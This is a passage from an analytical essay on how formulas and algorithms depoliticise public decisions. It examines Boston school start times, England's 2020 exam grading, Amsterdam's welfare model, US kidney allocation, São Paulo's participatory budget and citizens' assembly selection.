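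Letting citizens choose the rule raises the same problem again. If all ten voters choose the rule, the six A voters can work out that the greedy rule gives them everything, and they will pick it. This is less damaging if people choose before they know which projects will be on the ballot, or choose for many years at a time, because they are then less sure which side they will be on. Some evidence suggests that people can judge a rule apart from their own winnings. In the Zurich experiment, students thought the greedy result fairer the more of their own projects it funded, but their view of equal shares was not linked to how many it funded. Pournaras reports that in Aarau even voters who lost tended to find the new method fair. The Zurich budget was fictional and the Aarau one small, so these results are weak grounds for expecting the same detachment in a dispute over a hospital.

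Spelling out the weights may also make agreement harder. Like Morozov's vaguely worded law, a list of projects can win support from people who disagree about its purpose. Two residents may both be happy with three cycle paths and two playgrounds, even if one thinks the result is proportional and the other thinks it is the least the city owes its poorer district. If officials ask them to agree on how much a poor resident's vote should count, they may be unable to. Some people would see that dispute as a good reason to leave the weights unstated, while others would welcome it as repoliticisation.

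## What happened when officials let a formula decide a contested question?

Four well-documented cases show what can happen when officials use a formula to make a choice between values. They concern school start times in Boston, exam grades in England, welfare checks in Amsterdam and the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. None involved a participatory budget or a citizens' assembly, but in each case officials consulted the people affected, so the records show how much those people could change.

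### School start times in Boston

Boston staggers its school day so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. In 1990 the city put its schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and said it would rotate them every five years, but never did. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. The district had to decide when each school should start, and any schedule would be bad for some people.

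The district ran a competition for a better bus system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it. As Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain in *From School Buses to Start Times*, the district had been asking residents about their values since 2016 and drew four goals from the answers. It wanted later starts for high schools, fewer elementary pupils leaving after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education pupils, and savings on buses that it could spend in classrooms. The software then looked for the schedule with the lowest weighted total:

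total cost = w₁ × cost on goal 1 + w₂ × cost on goal 2 + …

Each goal had a weight that represented how much policymakers cared about it. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked one of the resulting schedules.

The plan was impressive by its own measures. Only 6% of high school students would start before 8:00, and 15% of elementary pupils would leave after 4:00. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular slot. Under the old schedule, that slot was the most common only for white students, and only 39% of them had it.

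The plan would also have changed the start times of 84% of the city's 125 schools. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 17 elementary schools faced a change of two hours or more. None of the four goals was to keep schools near their existing times, so a schedule could do well on all of them and still severely disrupt a family's day.

About 10,000 students, relatives and staff had taken part in the consultation, through 17 meetings and other contacts. They discussed what a good schedule should achieve, but Goodman says they had no chance to try out the model or see how it would affect their own school. The School Committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and parents then learned the new times, which moved some children's start from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters carried signs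 reading "Families over algorithms". The Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, objected that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, and could not easily arrange or afford care after a school day that ended before 2:00. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, parents and students from a local alliance rejected the district's starting point and proposed respect for families as the guiding value.

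Two weeks after the vote, Superintendent Tommy Chang dropped the schedule. In a letter reprinted in Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes* (2017), he said the plan would have achieved the district's goal but had disrupted families more than intended.

That same day the Boston Globe ran an article headed "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", by Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union and Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab. They blamed the political process that had chosen what the software should optimise. Ito (2018) reconsidered in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, after the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, though white families make up about 15% of the school system. He came to think that the plan was better for most people, and that they would have agreed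 if they had understood its purpose.

The defence is partly right, because officials did choose the weights, but modellers make choices too. Ito notes that the team could have added constraints to prevent extreme results, such as a school day ending at 1:30, but did not. His second thoughts are also open to doubt, since the NAACP was not speaking for privileged white parents. Goodman concedes that the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however well the city explained it. Still, the protest left in place a timetable that served poorer students badly, and schools with high concentrations of poorer children had also answered the district's survey less often. Returning an issue to public dispute may favour the people with the most time and confidence.

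Bertsimas and his co-authors hoped to let leaders decide "not on the political whims of special interest groups" but on a standard the community had agreed on. This wording is discursive depoliticisation, because it treats a parent who objects to the standard as a special interest. In the same paper, though, they call the families' concerns legitimate and propose adding them to the model. Martin described the algorithm's limits better when he told Sparks (2019), in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*, that it "is not able to make a political decision" and can only show trade-offs.

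The district kept the team's bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year without making the average ride longer. Nobody marched against the routes, because most families agreed on what a good bus route was. The team had used the same kind of mathematics for the contested plan that same year.

Delarue and Martin tried again in San Francisco, where a state law required later starts. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, they stopped looking for the best schedule and built a quick tool that found thousands of good enough ones. Policymakers could add constraints by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet and get a new schedule in seconds. All 133 schools changed their times in 2021, and the district saved more than $5 million a year. The team's study, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, draws on a survey of about 27,000 parents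 and staff. A majority of the elementary school families and staff who answered approved, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

The San Francisco case suggests that the Boston plan did not fail simply because it used optimisation. It is weaker evidence that interactive tools prevent conflict. The law forced the district to act, and schools were teaching online that year, so families were not giving up a current routine. The tool was mainly for officials, although *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) lists principals and parents among the users of such tools there. Satisfaction also varied between groups in survey results presented by Georgia Tech (2023). It averaged 3.26, ranging from 3.68 among Pacific Islander respondents to 2.90 among American Indians and Alaskan Natives, with African Americans at 2.98.

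### Exam grades in England

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England, including the A levels that determine university places, because of the pandemic. Students still needed grades, and teachers could estimate them. But the exam regulator, Ofqual, decided not to rely on these estimates alone because, according to its *Privacy impact statement* (2020), some schools would be severe and others generous, which would be unfair to students and damage trust in the grades.

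Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed Ofqual to ensure that, as far as possible, the spread of grades was similar to that of previous years. Ofqual then held a public consultation in April and received more than 12,000 responses, but these could only affect how it met that goal.

Each school sent in a predicted grade for every student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Pearson's *Understanding how grades will be awarded in summer 2020* (2020), an exam board's guide for schools, lists the other data: past national results, the school's own recent results, and how this year's students had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' students. For each grade in each subject, Ofqual's model calculated:

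share of the class receiving the grade = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade. The model used national patterns to predict, from earlier exam results alone, the share of this year's class that would get the grade (q) and the share of past classes that should have got it (p). The last term, r, is the share of students whose earlier results Ofqual could trace.

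Suppose 20% of a school's recent chemistry students got an A, though their earlier results predicted 25%. This year's class is stronger, with a prediction of 30%, and Ofqual has everyone's earlier results. The formula sets the share of As at 20% + (30% − 25%) = 25%, so a class of 20 gets five As, which go to the top five students in the teacher's ranking. If the teacher had predicted seven As, two students lose theirs. The school's past shortfall of five points also carries over to this year's students, who had nothing to do with it. Ofqual then adjusts the results slightly to reach the intended national totals.

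A school's past results are a poor guide to the grades of a class of four. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, and blended them with the model's grades for classes of up to about 15. The exception was statistically sensible, but it favoured private schools, which have more small classes, because teachers' grades were usually higher than the model's. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

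Outsiders had little chance to spot such effects. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts in April but objected to the confidentiality terms, and they never joined. *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, which the Higher Education Policy Institute published before results day, warned that the model might overrule as many as 30% of schools' grades and that its details remained unclear. Ofqual explained the method fully only on 13 August, the day students got their A-level results, in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

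The model had lowered 39% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted, nearly all of them by one grade. Some of the students most at risk of a lowered grade were very able ones at schools with average results, because the formula used each school's past share of each grade, and a school that never got an A* had a share of zero. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* shows that the regulator had looked for such students before results day. These students could not appeal against their teachers' predictions or ranking.

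Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual gave way and agreed to award students their teachers' grade wherever it was higher than the calculated one. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* says that calculated grades "did not command public confidence". By the time the grades changed, universities had filled many of their places based on the first results.

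Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". The defence made in Boston fits better, because the model had done almost exactly what a minister asked and kept national results close to those of earlier years. Ministers had chosen a goal for the whole country, but each student wanted to know whether their own grade was right. The model could meet the national goal and still give individual students the wrong grades, and no improvement to it could have shown what a student would have written in an exam that never took place.

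Abandoning the formula also caused problems. The share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter to well over a third, and did not return to its earlier level until 2023. Students whose teachers had predicted cautiously were now competing with students whose teachers had been more generous, which was the unfairness Ofqual had set out to prevent. In 2021, when exams were again impossible, the government relied on teachers' judgement instead of an algorithm.

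### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department had to decide which benefit applications to examine more closely before the city paid. It developed Smart Check, a model trained on past cases that used 15 data points about each applicant to pick out applications for staff to investigate. The city set the goal itself. In the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the city argues for a pilot mainly on the grounds that the model could judge which applications were worth investigating better than an employee could, and that it treated people more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, including age, nationality and country of birth.

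Dutch officials had strong reasons to care about the second point. The national government had resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk model had singled out people without Dutch nationality. Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias, found some and revised the model. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, judged that the city was trying to act responsibly. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

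The people affected took part through the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the model's design and use. But the journalists found that members also objected to the project itself, and the city went ahead. These accounts are compatible, since someone who opposes using software to sort benefit applicants by risk may still try to make it less harmful if it is coming anyway. The university's description mentions only the advice, so a reader might mistake the council's involvement for agreement.

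The city then ran the model on live applications in 2023. The pilot found the system "still not fair and effective", according to the Pulitzer Center, which republished the investigation. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, and the city scrapped the project.

Amsterdam arguably behaved best of the four authorities. It published what it was doing, tested on a limited scale and stopped when the results were bad. Critics of solutionism can still point out that the pilot could test only whether the model was fair and accurate enough, when the council had asked whether the city should have such a model at all. If Smart Check had passed, the council's objection would have been just as strong and would probably have changed nothing. Such objections seem to be common, since the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*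 describes a basic rejection of AI in welfare decisions among benefit recipients elsewhere.

### Donated kidneys in the United States

About twenty years ago, American patients who needed a kidney from a dead donor moved up the list mostly by waiting. Some young patients needed a second transplant because their first kidney soon wore out, while some old patients died with kidneys that would have worked for decades more. There are never enough kidneys, so the question was who should come first. Friedewald, Samana and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Kidney Allocation System* that without more kidneys, any new rule only moves them from one group of patients to another.

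The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system under a federal contract, had doctors, patients and donor families on its committees and board. In 2003 its board ordered a review and held public hearings. A leading proposal was to rank patients by "life years from transplant", the extra years a patient could expect to live with a new kidney compared with staying on the waiting list. In the 1990s, patients aged 20 to 39 were estimated to live about 14 more years without a transplant and 31 with one, a gain of 17. Those aged 60 to 74 were estimated to live about 6 more years without a transplant and 10 with one, a gain of 4. A system that maximised years of life would therefore have favoured younger patients in almost every comparison.

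The OPTN took this idea to a public forum in Dallas in 2007, asked for written comments in 2008 and held another forum in St Louis in 2009. Many people objected that it would push older patients aside. In 2011 the kidney committee proposed a milder plan that would give most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Critics said this would break federal law on age discrimination, and the committee withdrew it the same year. It put a third plan out for public comment in 2012. The board approved an amended version in June 2013, which took effect in December 2014.

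The compromise, known as longevity matching, uses two scores. One estimates how long a donated kidney will last. The other estimates how long a patient will live after a transplant, based on four facts listed in the American Society of Nephrology's *Improvements to the Kidney Allocation System*: age, time on dialysis, any earlier organ transplant, and diabetes. The best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival, a group for which a healthy 50-year-old can still qualify. For the other 80%, the survival score does not count, and waiting time again matters most, with extra priority for patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' organs.

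The compromise had a price, which UNOS (2013), the contractor that ran the network, put to its board. These were its estimates of the years of life that each proposal would gain:

| Proposal | Years of life gained |
|---|---|
| Life years from transplant, with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 |
| Life years from transplant | 25,794 |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 |
| Age matching | 14,044 |
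| Longevity matching | 8,380 |

The board adopted the last approach, giving up about two thirds of the gain expected from the second proposal. People who want the system to save as many years of life as possible will see this as thousands of years lost to politics, while others will see it as a loss that was necessary to give a 65-year-old a fair chance. The models were useful to both sides because they gave people a definite number of years to argue about.

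The argument continued after 2014. A dialysis patient wrote in Healio (2016) that the rule was age discrimination, because each birthday and each day on dialysis made the score worse. That is a fair description of how the score works. Few patients over 55 qualify for the best kidneys, even though the committee had dropped explicit age matching. In November 2022 the committee considered extending longevity matching beyond the top groups (OPTN, *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary*, 2022). Members supported modelling the idea because it could make better use of kidneys, but they listed earlier public feeling about older patients, including the reaction to the life-years proposal, among the things to consider.

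A dispute about race changed another part of the calculations. A common test of kidney function included an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which set back their place in the queue. The OPTN banned the adjustment in 2022 and ordered hospitals to correct affected patients' waiting times from 2023. In 2024 it also removed the donor's race from the kidney score. In February 2025, the New York Times reported that organ officials had been skipping patients at the top of the lists for nearly a fifth of transplants, which raised the question of whether people were following any formula. Longevity matching was still in force in 2025, when transplant specialists were asking in print whether the kidney score needed another revision.

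### Where people could change the goal

The four cases differ most in what people could change before officials took the decision.

| Case | What people could influence beforehand | What was already settled | When opposition peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Broad aims of the schedule | Weights, and how far a school could move | When families saw their own school's time |
| England | Method of adjusting grades | Keeping national results steady | When students received their grades |
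| Amsterdam | Design and use of the model | Whether to score applicants at all | Before the pilot, inside an advisory council |
| Kidneys | The goal itself, over about ten years | The shortage of kidneys | Before the rule took effect |

Boston's plan collapsed within two weeks even though residents had helped choose its goals, which English students and Dutch welfare recipients could not do. Most people will agree to a goal like "high school students should start later", but they can only judge how much they are willing to give up for it when they see the consequences. Boston showed residents the consequences after the vote. The kidney committee published modelled results for several competing goals, then changed the goal in response to what people said about them. San Francisco did something similar on a smaller scale, though mainly with officials.

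Time probably mattered too. The OPTN debated for ten years before it changed anything, while patients died under a rule that nearly everyone considered poor. Ofqual had about five months, too little time to hold public forums in several cities. But it could have published the model in June and let schools test it on their own past results. Schools would then have reported the problems with small classes and outstanding students before 13 August.

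The fourth link in the argument about depoliticisation was that public conflict fades once a formula makes the choice. In Boston and England, however, conflict grew sharply, because critics could name a school or a student and blame an identifiable formula. This is repoliticisation after a visible failure, although in Boston the failure was in a plan that had not taken effect. In Amsterdam the objection neither grew nor faded, and the city dropped the model for other reasons.

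Conflict had been quieter before the new formulas arrived. Boston's unequal start times had lasted since 1990 without reform because nobody could work out what a change would cost. The MIT team's curves made the trade-offs visible, and people began to fight about them. English exam boards had used statistical predictions for years to hold national results steady, with little public interest, because students still sat their own papers. When exams came back, so did the predictions, and the arguments mostly stopped. Among these cases, conflict faded most clearly around an old formula that people were used to, which helped to steady exam results that most people accepted as fair. The kidney dispute also became quieter after 2014 and moved into committees of specialists, but only after patients had helped to change the goal. The quiet could reflect legitimacy, or a subject too technical for most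 people to follow.

These cases don't show how often formulas depoliticise a decision. Most of the well-documented cases are failures, because failures attract reporters, official inquiries and academic papers. Formulas that work well get little attention, as do those that take a choice away from people without their noticing. The exceptions have a different bias, since the designers of the San Francisco tool also wrote the study of it. If Boston's new schedule had moved school start times by only ten minutes a year, residents might never have learned that there was anything to object to, and the case would have gone unreported.

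## At which steps can automation take decisions out of citizens' hands?

In Amsterdam, Boston and England, a single formula determined a single decision, so critics knew what to attack. A participatory budget is harder to follow. Many people handle a resident's idea before construction starts, and at nearly every stage someone makes a judgement that software could make instead. Sousa and colleagues describe these stages for São Paulo's Citizen Budget. The programme's website does not use AI, so their study records who decides at each stage now, and with what results.

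São Paulo has about 12 million residents and 32 administrative districts. Residents make proposals at public hearings or on the Participe Mais website, which runs on free software that Madrid City Council created. The researchers read the city's decrees and reports, inspected the website and interviewed officials who run the programme. They did not interview residents, so their account of what residents think is second-hand.

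### From the budget to the appeals

The first decision is how much money each district gets. Under a 2025 decree every district gets R$10 million, or R$320 million a year in all. Before that, winning proposals had no money set aside and competed with everything else in the city's budget, so the decree was a gain for residents. In 2025 voters in outlying districts mostly chose basic sanitation and street lighting, while those in the centre mostly chose cycling and walking routes and cultural facilities. An equal split is a decision about fairness, because it treats both sets of choices as equally urgent. Critics have objected to this, and the rule is simple enough for anyone to see what is wrong with it. A computer could instead divide the money by need, using data on income, housing and services, and poorer districts would probably do better. But officials would have to decide how much each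 kind of need counts, and residents would find a bad choice harder to spot.

The R$10 million is also the limit for any one proposal, and the city automatically rules out anything that costs more, however many people want it. This rule doesn't need a computer, but it has the effect that critics of automation fear, because nobody considers the proposal's merits.

Residents submitted 2,414 proposals in 2025. One official said that 60% came from the hearings, where people discuss their demands in groups, and the rest came through the website, where people enter personal details and choose a category such as mobility or health. Software could assign the categories or merge similar proposals, and either step can change what somebody asked for. For example, a parent's request for a safe crossing outside a school may be filed under traffic, alongside a plan to make cars go faster.

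The next step cuts the most proposals. In each district, an elected participatory council picks ten popular proposals, based partly on how many people endorsed them on the website and partly on how well they fit the regional plan. That makes 320 in total, so about seven in eight proposals go no further. The council also adds five "technical" proposals for needs that the city has long neglected, although choosing among those needs is as political as its other decisions.

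A computer could easily rank the proposals by endorsements and fit with the plan. Such a ranking would favour people who use the website. Computers account for 92% of visits to it, whereas residents of outlying districts mostly go online by phone. *Artificial Intelligence for Participation* (Campagnucci, Vaz et al., 2025), a policy brief by an overlapping group of researchers, also mentions analyses suggesting that ranking opinions by votes can reduce the range of views. Councillors who know their area can correct for this, but many have had too little training, and no regular procedure brings in favela residents or homeless people. If a council does not make its choices, the city's staff make them, so residents can lose this decision without any software.

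City departments then check whether the 15 proposals from each district are legal, affordable and practical, which takes about 20 days. In 2025 they judged about 30% unfeasible. Sousa and colleagues give this in one place as a share of the proposals checked and in another as a share of everything residents submitted. If it is a share of the proposals checked, there were about 144 refusals, fewer than the 217 appeals that followed. So either it is a share of all submissions, or councils appealed more than once against some decisions.

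Proposals were refused mainly because they conflicted with the city's existing plans for a sector, such as transport or housing, and most refusals had little to do with engineering. Such a conflict can be a good reason to refuse, since a plan may protect a flood plain or reserve money for something more urgent. But a plan is an earlier decision that the city could change. An official who calls a proposal "unfeasible" because it conflicts with a plan presents a choice between two policies as a fact about the proposal. A program that checked proposals against the plans would do the same, faster and more consistently.

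The city introduced appeals in 2025. Only the councils can file them, and they have five working days to give detailed technical or legal reasons, preferably with documents attached. A resident whose idea the city has refused therefore has to persuade a council to appeal. About 39 of the 217 appeals (18%) changed the decision. Areas with better-organised councils filed 73% of all appeals. The seven civil servants handling the appeals could not examine each one thoroughly in time.

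Sousa and colleagues take the low success rate partly as a sign that many refused proposals conflicted with the city's plans. They may be right, but the review was rushed, so its results are weak evidence of how many refusals were justified. If the city trained a system on these decisions, it would learn to turn down four appeals in five, including any of the kind that overworked staff had wrongly turned down. A tool that helped badly organised councils write the technical case would do more for residents, because the form favours councils that can call on an engineer or a lawyer.

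### From the vote to the finished works

Residents vote in August and September. Each can rank up to five proposals in a district, and the system funds the winners until the R$10 million runs out. Counting is already automatic, and the counting rule contains value choices like those in the ten-voter example. Until 2025 the vote came before the feasibility check. Sousa and colleagues report that reversing the order led to a 40% drop in frustration over winning proposals that the city later refused.

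Screening proposals before the vote also has a drawback that they do not discuss. When officials rejected projects after the vote, a refusal could embarrass the city because everyone knew how many people had voted for the project. Now officials remove proposals before the vote, so nobody finds out how popular they would have been. Residents are less frustrated partly because they no longer see projects they voted for refused, which is close to what critics mean by depoliticisation.

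After the vote, officials rewrite the winning proposals in the language of the city budget, with targets and sums of money. "Build daycare center" becomes "expansion of daycare network". An LLM could do this rewording in seconds, but it involves a choice between committing the city to what residents asked for and giving departments more freedom. The second phrase would let the city add places at an existing centre on the other side of the district, which may be a sensible use of the money but may be no use to the parents who voted. Officials also sometimes adapt popular projects to existing plans at this stage, and about 12% of cases need extra legal drafting to settle which department is responsible.

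In October the city holds hearings to explain what it has decided. Officials present their analyses for 45 minutes, and then each member of the public may speak for two minutes. In 2025 only 12% of those who had taken part earlier attended. Of those attending, 78% were men and 65% were over 50. In 60% of the districts no specialist attended, so the explanations were superficial. A chatbot with access to the files could probably explain a refusal better than an official who has not read them, but it could not reconsider the refusal. The city has tried interactive chats and explanatory graphics, but they have not brought people back.

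The last stage is monitoring, which Sousa and colleagues consider the weakest. In 2024 the official figure for completed works was 89%, but on-site inspections could confirm only 37%. The two figures may not be comparable, because the study describes the 89% once as spending on maintenance and once as projects marked "completed". If the 89% refers to spending, the city may have paid for works that inspectors could not find, which would also be a concern. About 22% of proposals went more than eight months without an update.

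### Participation was weak before any AI

The programme has been losing voters for years.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 3,519 | 3,130 | 2,023 | 3,313 | 2,414 |
| Votes | 43,000 | 24,578 | 12,005 | 15,328 | 6,070 |
| Winning proposals | 163 | 162 | 170 | 192 | 116 |
| Commitments by departments | 70 | 84 | 89 | 111 | 83 |

Votes fell by 86% over these years, while proposals fell by only 31%. In 2025 an average of 190 votes decided how each district would spend its R$10 million. An official blamed distrust, poor digital access and too little publicity. The hearings may also explain part of the gap, since people can make a proposal in person but vote on the website. It is unclear from the study whether poorer districts take part less, because it reports more votes per district on the outskirts than in the centre but also greater participation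 in richer central districts.

The monitoring figures make distrust a plausible reason, but one row of the table is evidence against it. If the departments' commitments all concern winning proposals, the departments accepted 43% of those proposals in 2021 and 72% in 2025, so votes collapsed while the city accepted a larger share. The lowest vote also came in the year the city introduced guaranteed money and appeals. Residents may not have heard about these improvements, or may have been judging the city by what it had built.

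In 2025 a spending limit, old plans, short deadlines and an overworked office narrowed what residents could decide, and no AI or other software contributed. The number of votes had already fallen by nearly two thirds between 2021 and 2024. Alnemr, the critic who described the "algocratic shortcut", makes a similar point in *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Weymouth. She argues that problems of power and of being listened to are old, and that AI changes their form. Automation could well improve on the programme as it ran in 2025.

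This reply to the critics is strong, but it does not show that automation would be harmless. In Boston, thousands of parents noticed the new start times within days. In a São Paulo district with 190 votes and a nearly empty feedback hearing, people might not notice for years if software stopped recommending a certain kind of project. Campagnucci and colleagues point out that AI can enter a participatory process at every stage from planning to evaluation, so several small transfers of judgement could add up even if none of them seemed worth a protest.

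### Which of the proposed tools would help residents?

Sousa and colleagues suggest an AI tool for almost every weakness they find. The case for giving power back to residents is strongest for the monitoring tools, because they would check the city's work. Software could read the departments' reports for deadlines, send alerts about delays, and compare photographs taken before and after the works to see whether anything had changed. This would automate few value judgements beyond deciding what counts as finished.

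These tools depend on accurate evidence. If departments marked works as completed when they were not, a program that reads the departments' reports would produce the same 89%. Photographs from residents and inspectors would be a better source. Ordinary software could fix some of the other problems without AI. The monitoring system is not connected to the one that manages the budget, and residents are not automatically notified about projects they voted for. Officials who started with an AI system when an email would do would be making the mistake Morozov describes, choosing the answer before looking at the problem.

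Help with drafting requests has more mixed effects. Many residents submit requests such as "improve healthcare", which officials cannot assess because they give no place, size or cost. An assistant could ask where the queues are and estimate what an extra consulting room would cost. This would help people who have never read a budget, and might reduce the advantage of those who know an architect. But the estimates would come from the city's past projects, which are mostly repairs to pavements, lighting and parks. An assistant that handled requests for such repairs well and others poorly would steer people towards repairs. Sousa and colleagues themselves criticise the programme for neglecting housing and inequality.

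Wording can also matter. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) cites earlier work by Alnemr that warned against systems that correct people's grammar, because they can shut out storytelling and non-standard language. LLMs handle both much better than older software did, but a form with a location and a cost still leaves out the story of a family whose kitchen floods every January. A city could keep the resident's own words beside the draft, so that councillors and voters can read both.

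The automated feasibility check would move the most judgement into software. Sousa and colleagues propose that the system compare each draft with plans, budget laws and past projects, warn of conflicts immediately, and suggest alternatives. This would spare people from waiting months to learn that their idea was illegal, but it could also lead them to drop requests before the city sees them. Suppose that 200 residents of a hillside district want drainage, but the plan for their area schedules it for the 2030s. The assistant tells each of them that the request conflicts with the plan and suggests repairing the pavement instead. If most accept, the city receives many requests for pavement repairs and few for drainage.

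Nobody has refused anything in this example, so there is no decision to appeal against. Officials also lose the evidence they would have had if 200 people had submitted an "unfeasible" proposal, which would have shown that the plan is out of step with what people want. Sousa and colleagues want residents to be able to appeal against automated assessments, but a resident who follows a helpful suggestion is unlikely to think of it as an assessment. The program would be much less worrying if it warned residents about the conflict but let them submit the proposal anyway, with the conflict noted for the council.

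Other tools can put the same information to better use by giving it to residents before they decide. Campagnucci and colleagues describe how Hamburg used interactive 3D models of the city to involve the public in decisions about 161 viable sites for housing refugees. Participants could compare the sites, but they still relied on someone else's definition of "viable".

To raise turnout, Sousa and colleagues suggest recommendation systems that would show residents the proposals that best match their profile. This may well get more people to vote, but two neighbours could then see different proposals for the same R$10 million, and a resident of a rich street might never come across the request for sewers a kilometre away.

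### Choosing participants by lot

A city can choose participants by lot, as most citizens' assemblies do, instead of depending on whoever turns up. Organisers usually invite many people at random, and a small share volunteer. The volunteers tend to be better educated than the population, so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as gender, age and schooling, and software draws a panel that meets them. The Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) explains that there are a vast number of ways to make this draw, each of which spreads the chance of being chosen differently.

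Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel of ten, which must have five women and five men, and five people with a degree and five without. The volunteers are 40 women with degrees, 10 women without, 30 men with degrees and 20 men without. Every rule in this table always meets the quotas.

| Rule for the draw | Women with degrees | Women without | Men with degrees | Men without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
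| Always five women with degrees and five men without | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Make the lowest chance as high as possible | 7.1% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Make the highest chance as low as possible | 8.3% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The percentages are each person's chance of being picked. The first rule produces a panel that looks balanced, though half the groups could never be on it. An organiser who drew panels by hand might do this without noticing. The second rule protects the people with the worst chances, and the third limits how high anyone's chance can be. The third also gives people less reason to lie, because a woman who hides her degree would only double her chance under it but would triple her chance under the second. Neither of these two rules is a mistake, so somebody has to choose between them. Ohren and colleagues describe a selection algorithm whose designers aim to make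 the chances as equal as possible within the quotas, and call this "maximal fairness". It is clearly better than the first rule, but the word "maximal" makes it easy to forget that there are several things to maximise.

The choice of quotas matters more than the choice of rule. If the organisers had set quotas for income instead of education, the panel and everyone's chances of being selected would have been different. Ohren and colleagues argue that people often present selection as a neutral, technical step, although it rests on political decisions about which categories matter and what representation means.

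### The Global Assembly and the Pacific islands

The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people online to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers first held a lottery of places, in which an algorithm picked 100 points on the globe using NASA population data. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the points as "fairly weighted toward population centers". Local organisations near each point then found several candidates, 675 in all, and a second lottery chose one person per point so that the assembly matched the world's population by age, gender, education, geography and attitude to climate change.

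The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis used an algorithm to choose the places its participants would come from, and none of them was in a Pacific island state. Ohren and colleagues, citing Alnemr (2021), write in *Citizens and intelligent machines* that the algorithm decided to exclude participants from these states "on the grounds of fairness", although climate change affects them more than almost anyone. That wording suggests a rule against them. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, instead describe an algorithm that weighted places by population, with a cap so that the most populous countries would not have too many seats. It drew places in 49 countries, and the Pacific islands, Haiti, the Bahamas and Puerto Rico were simply not drawn. Their evaluation was not independent, since Curato had chaired one of the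 assembly's advisory committees.

The evaluation is more accurate about how this happened, but the criticism still holds. A country of 900,000 people, about the size of Fiji, has roughly 0.01% of the world's population, so it would get one of the 100 points about once in 90 lotteries. Ten such countries together would have about a one in nine chance of getting any. Weighting the draw by population made the islands' absence very likely, even without a rule excluding them. Small countries could still be selected, as Singapore was with 0.07% of the world's population.

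Two ideas of fairness conflict here. Under the first, every person on earth should have the same chance of being chosen, wherever they live. On this view the islanders were treated like everyone else, and giving them a higher chance would discount people in Nigeria or Bangladesh, who may also be in danger from the climate. Under the second, people with more at stake should have more say, or at least a group facing the loss of its land should be heard. A guaranteed seat for a country of 900,000 would make each of its residents more than 80 times as likely to be chosen as somebody in India, which had 18 seats. The organisers decided whether that was too much, a question no calculation can settle.

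The organisers have since changed their approach. The next global assembly, on food and climate, met online from January to March 2026 with 105 members. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains that the new lottery again gave people a nearly equal chance, but had to include at least 60 countries and gave a slightly higher allowance to those most vulnerable to climate change. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), a report published as the assembly opened, confirms the adjustment. The members came from more than 60 countries, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, and Democracy Without Borders mentions that these included small island states. The effect on any one country was still small. Even if the allowance had doubled an islander's chance, a country the size of Fiji would get a seat only about once in 40 lotteries. But the organisers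 had published their idea of fairness as a few rules, so critics could say exactly what they objected to and the organisers could change it.

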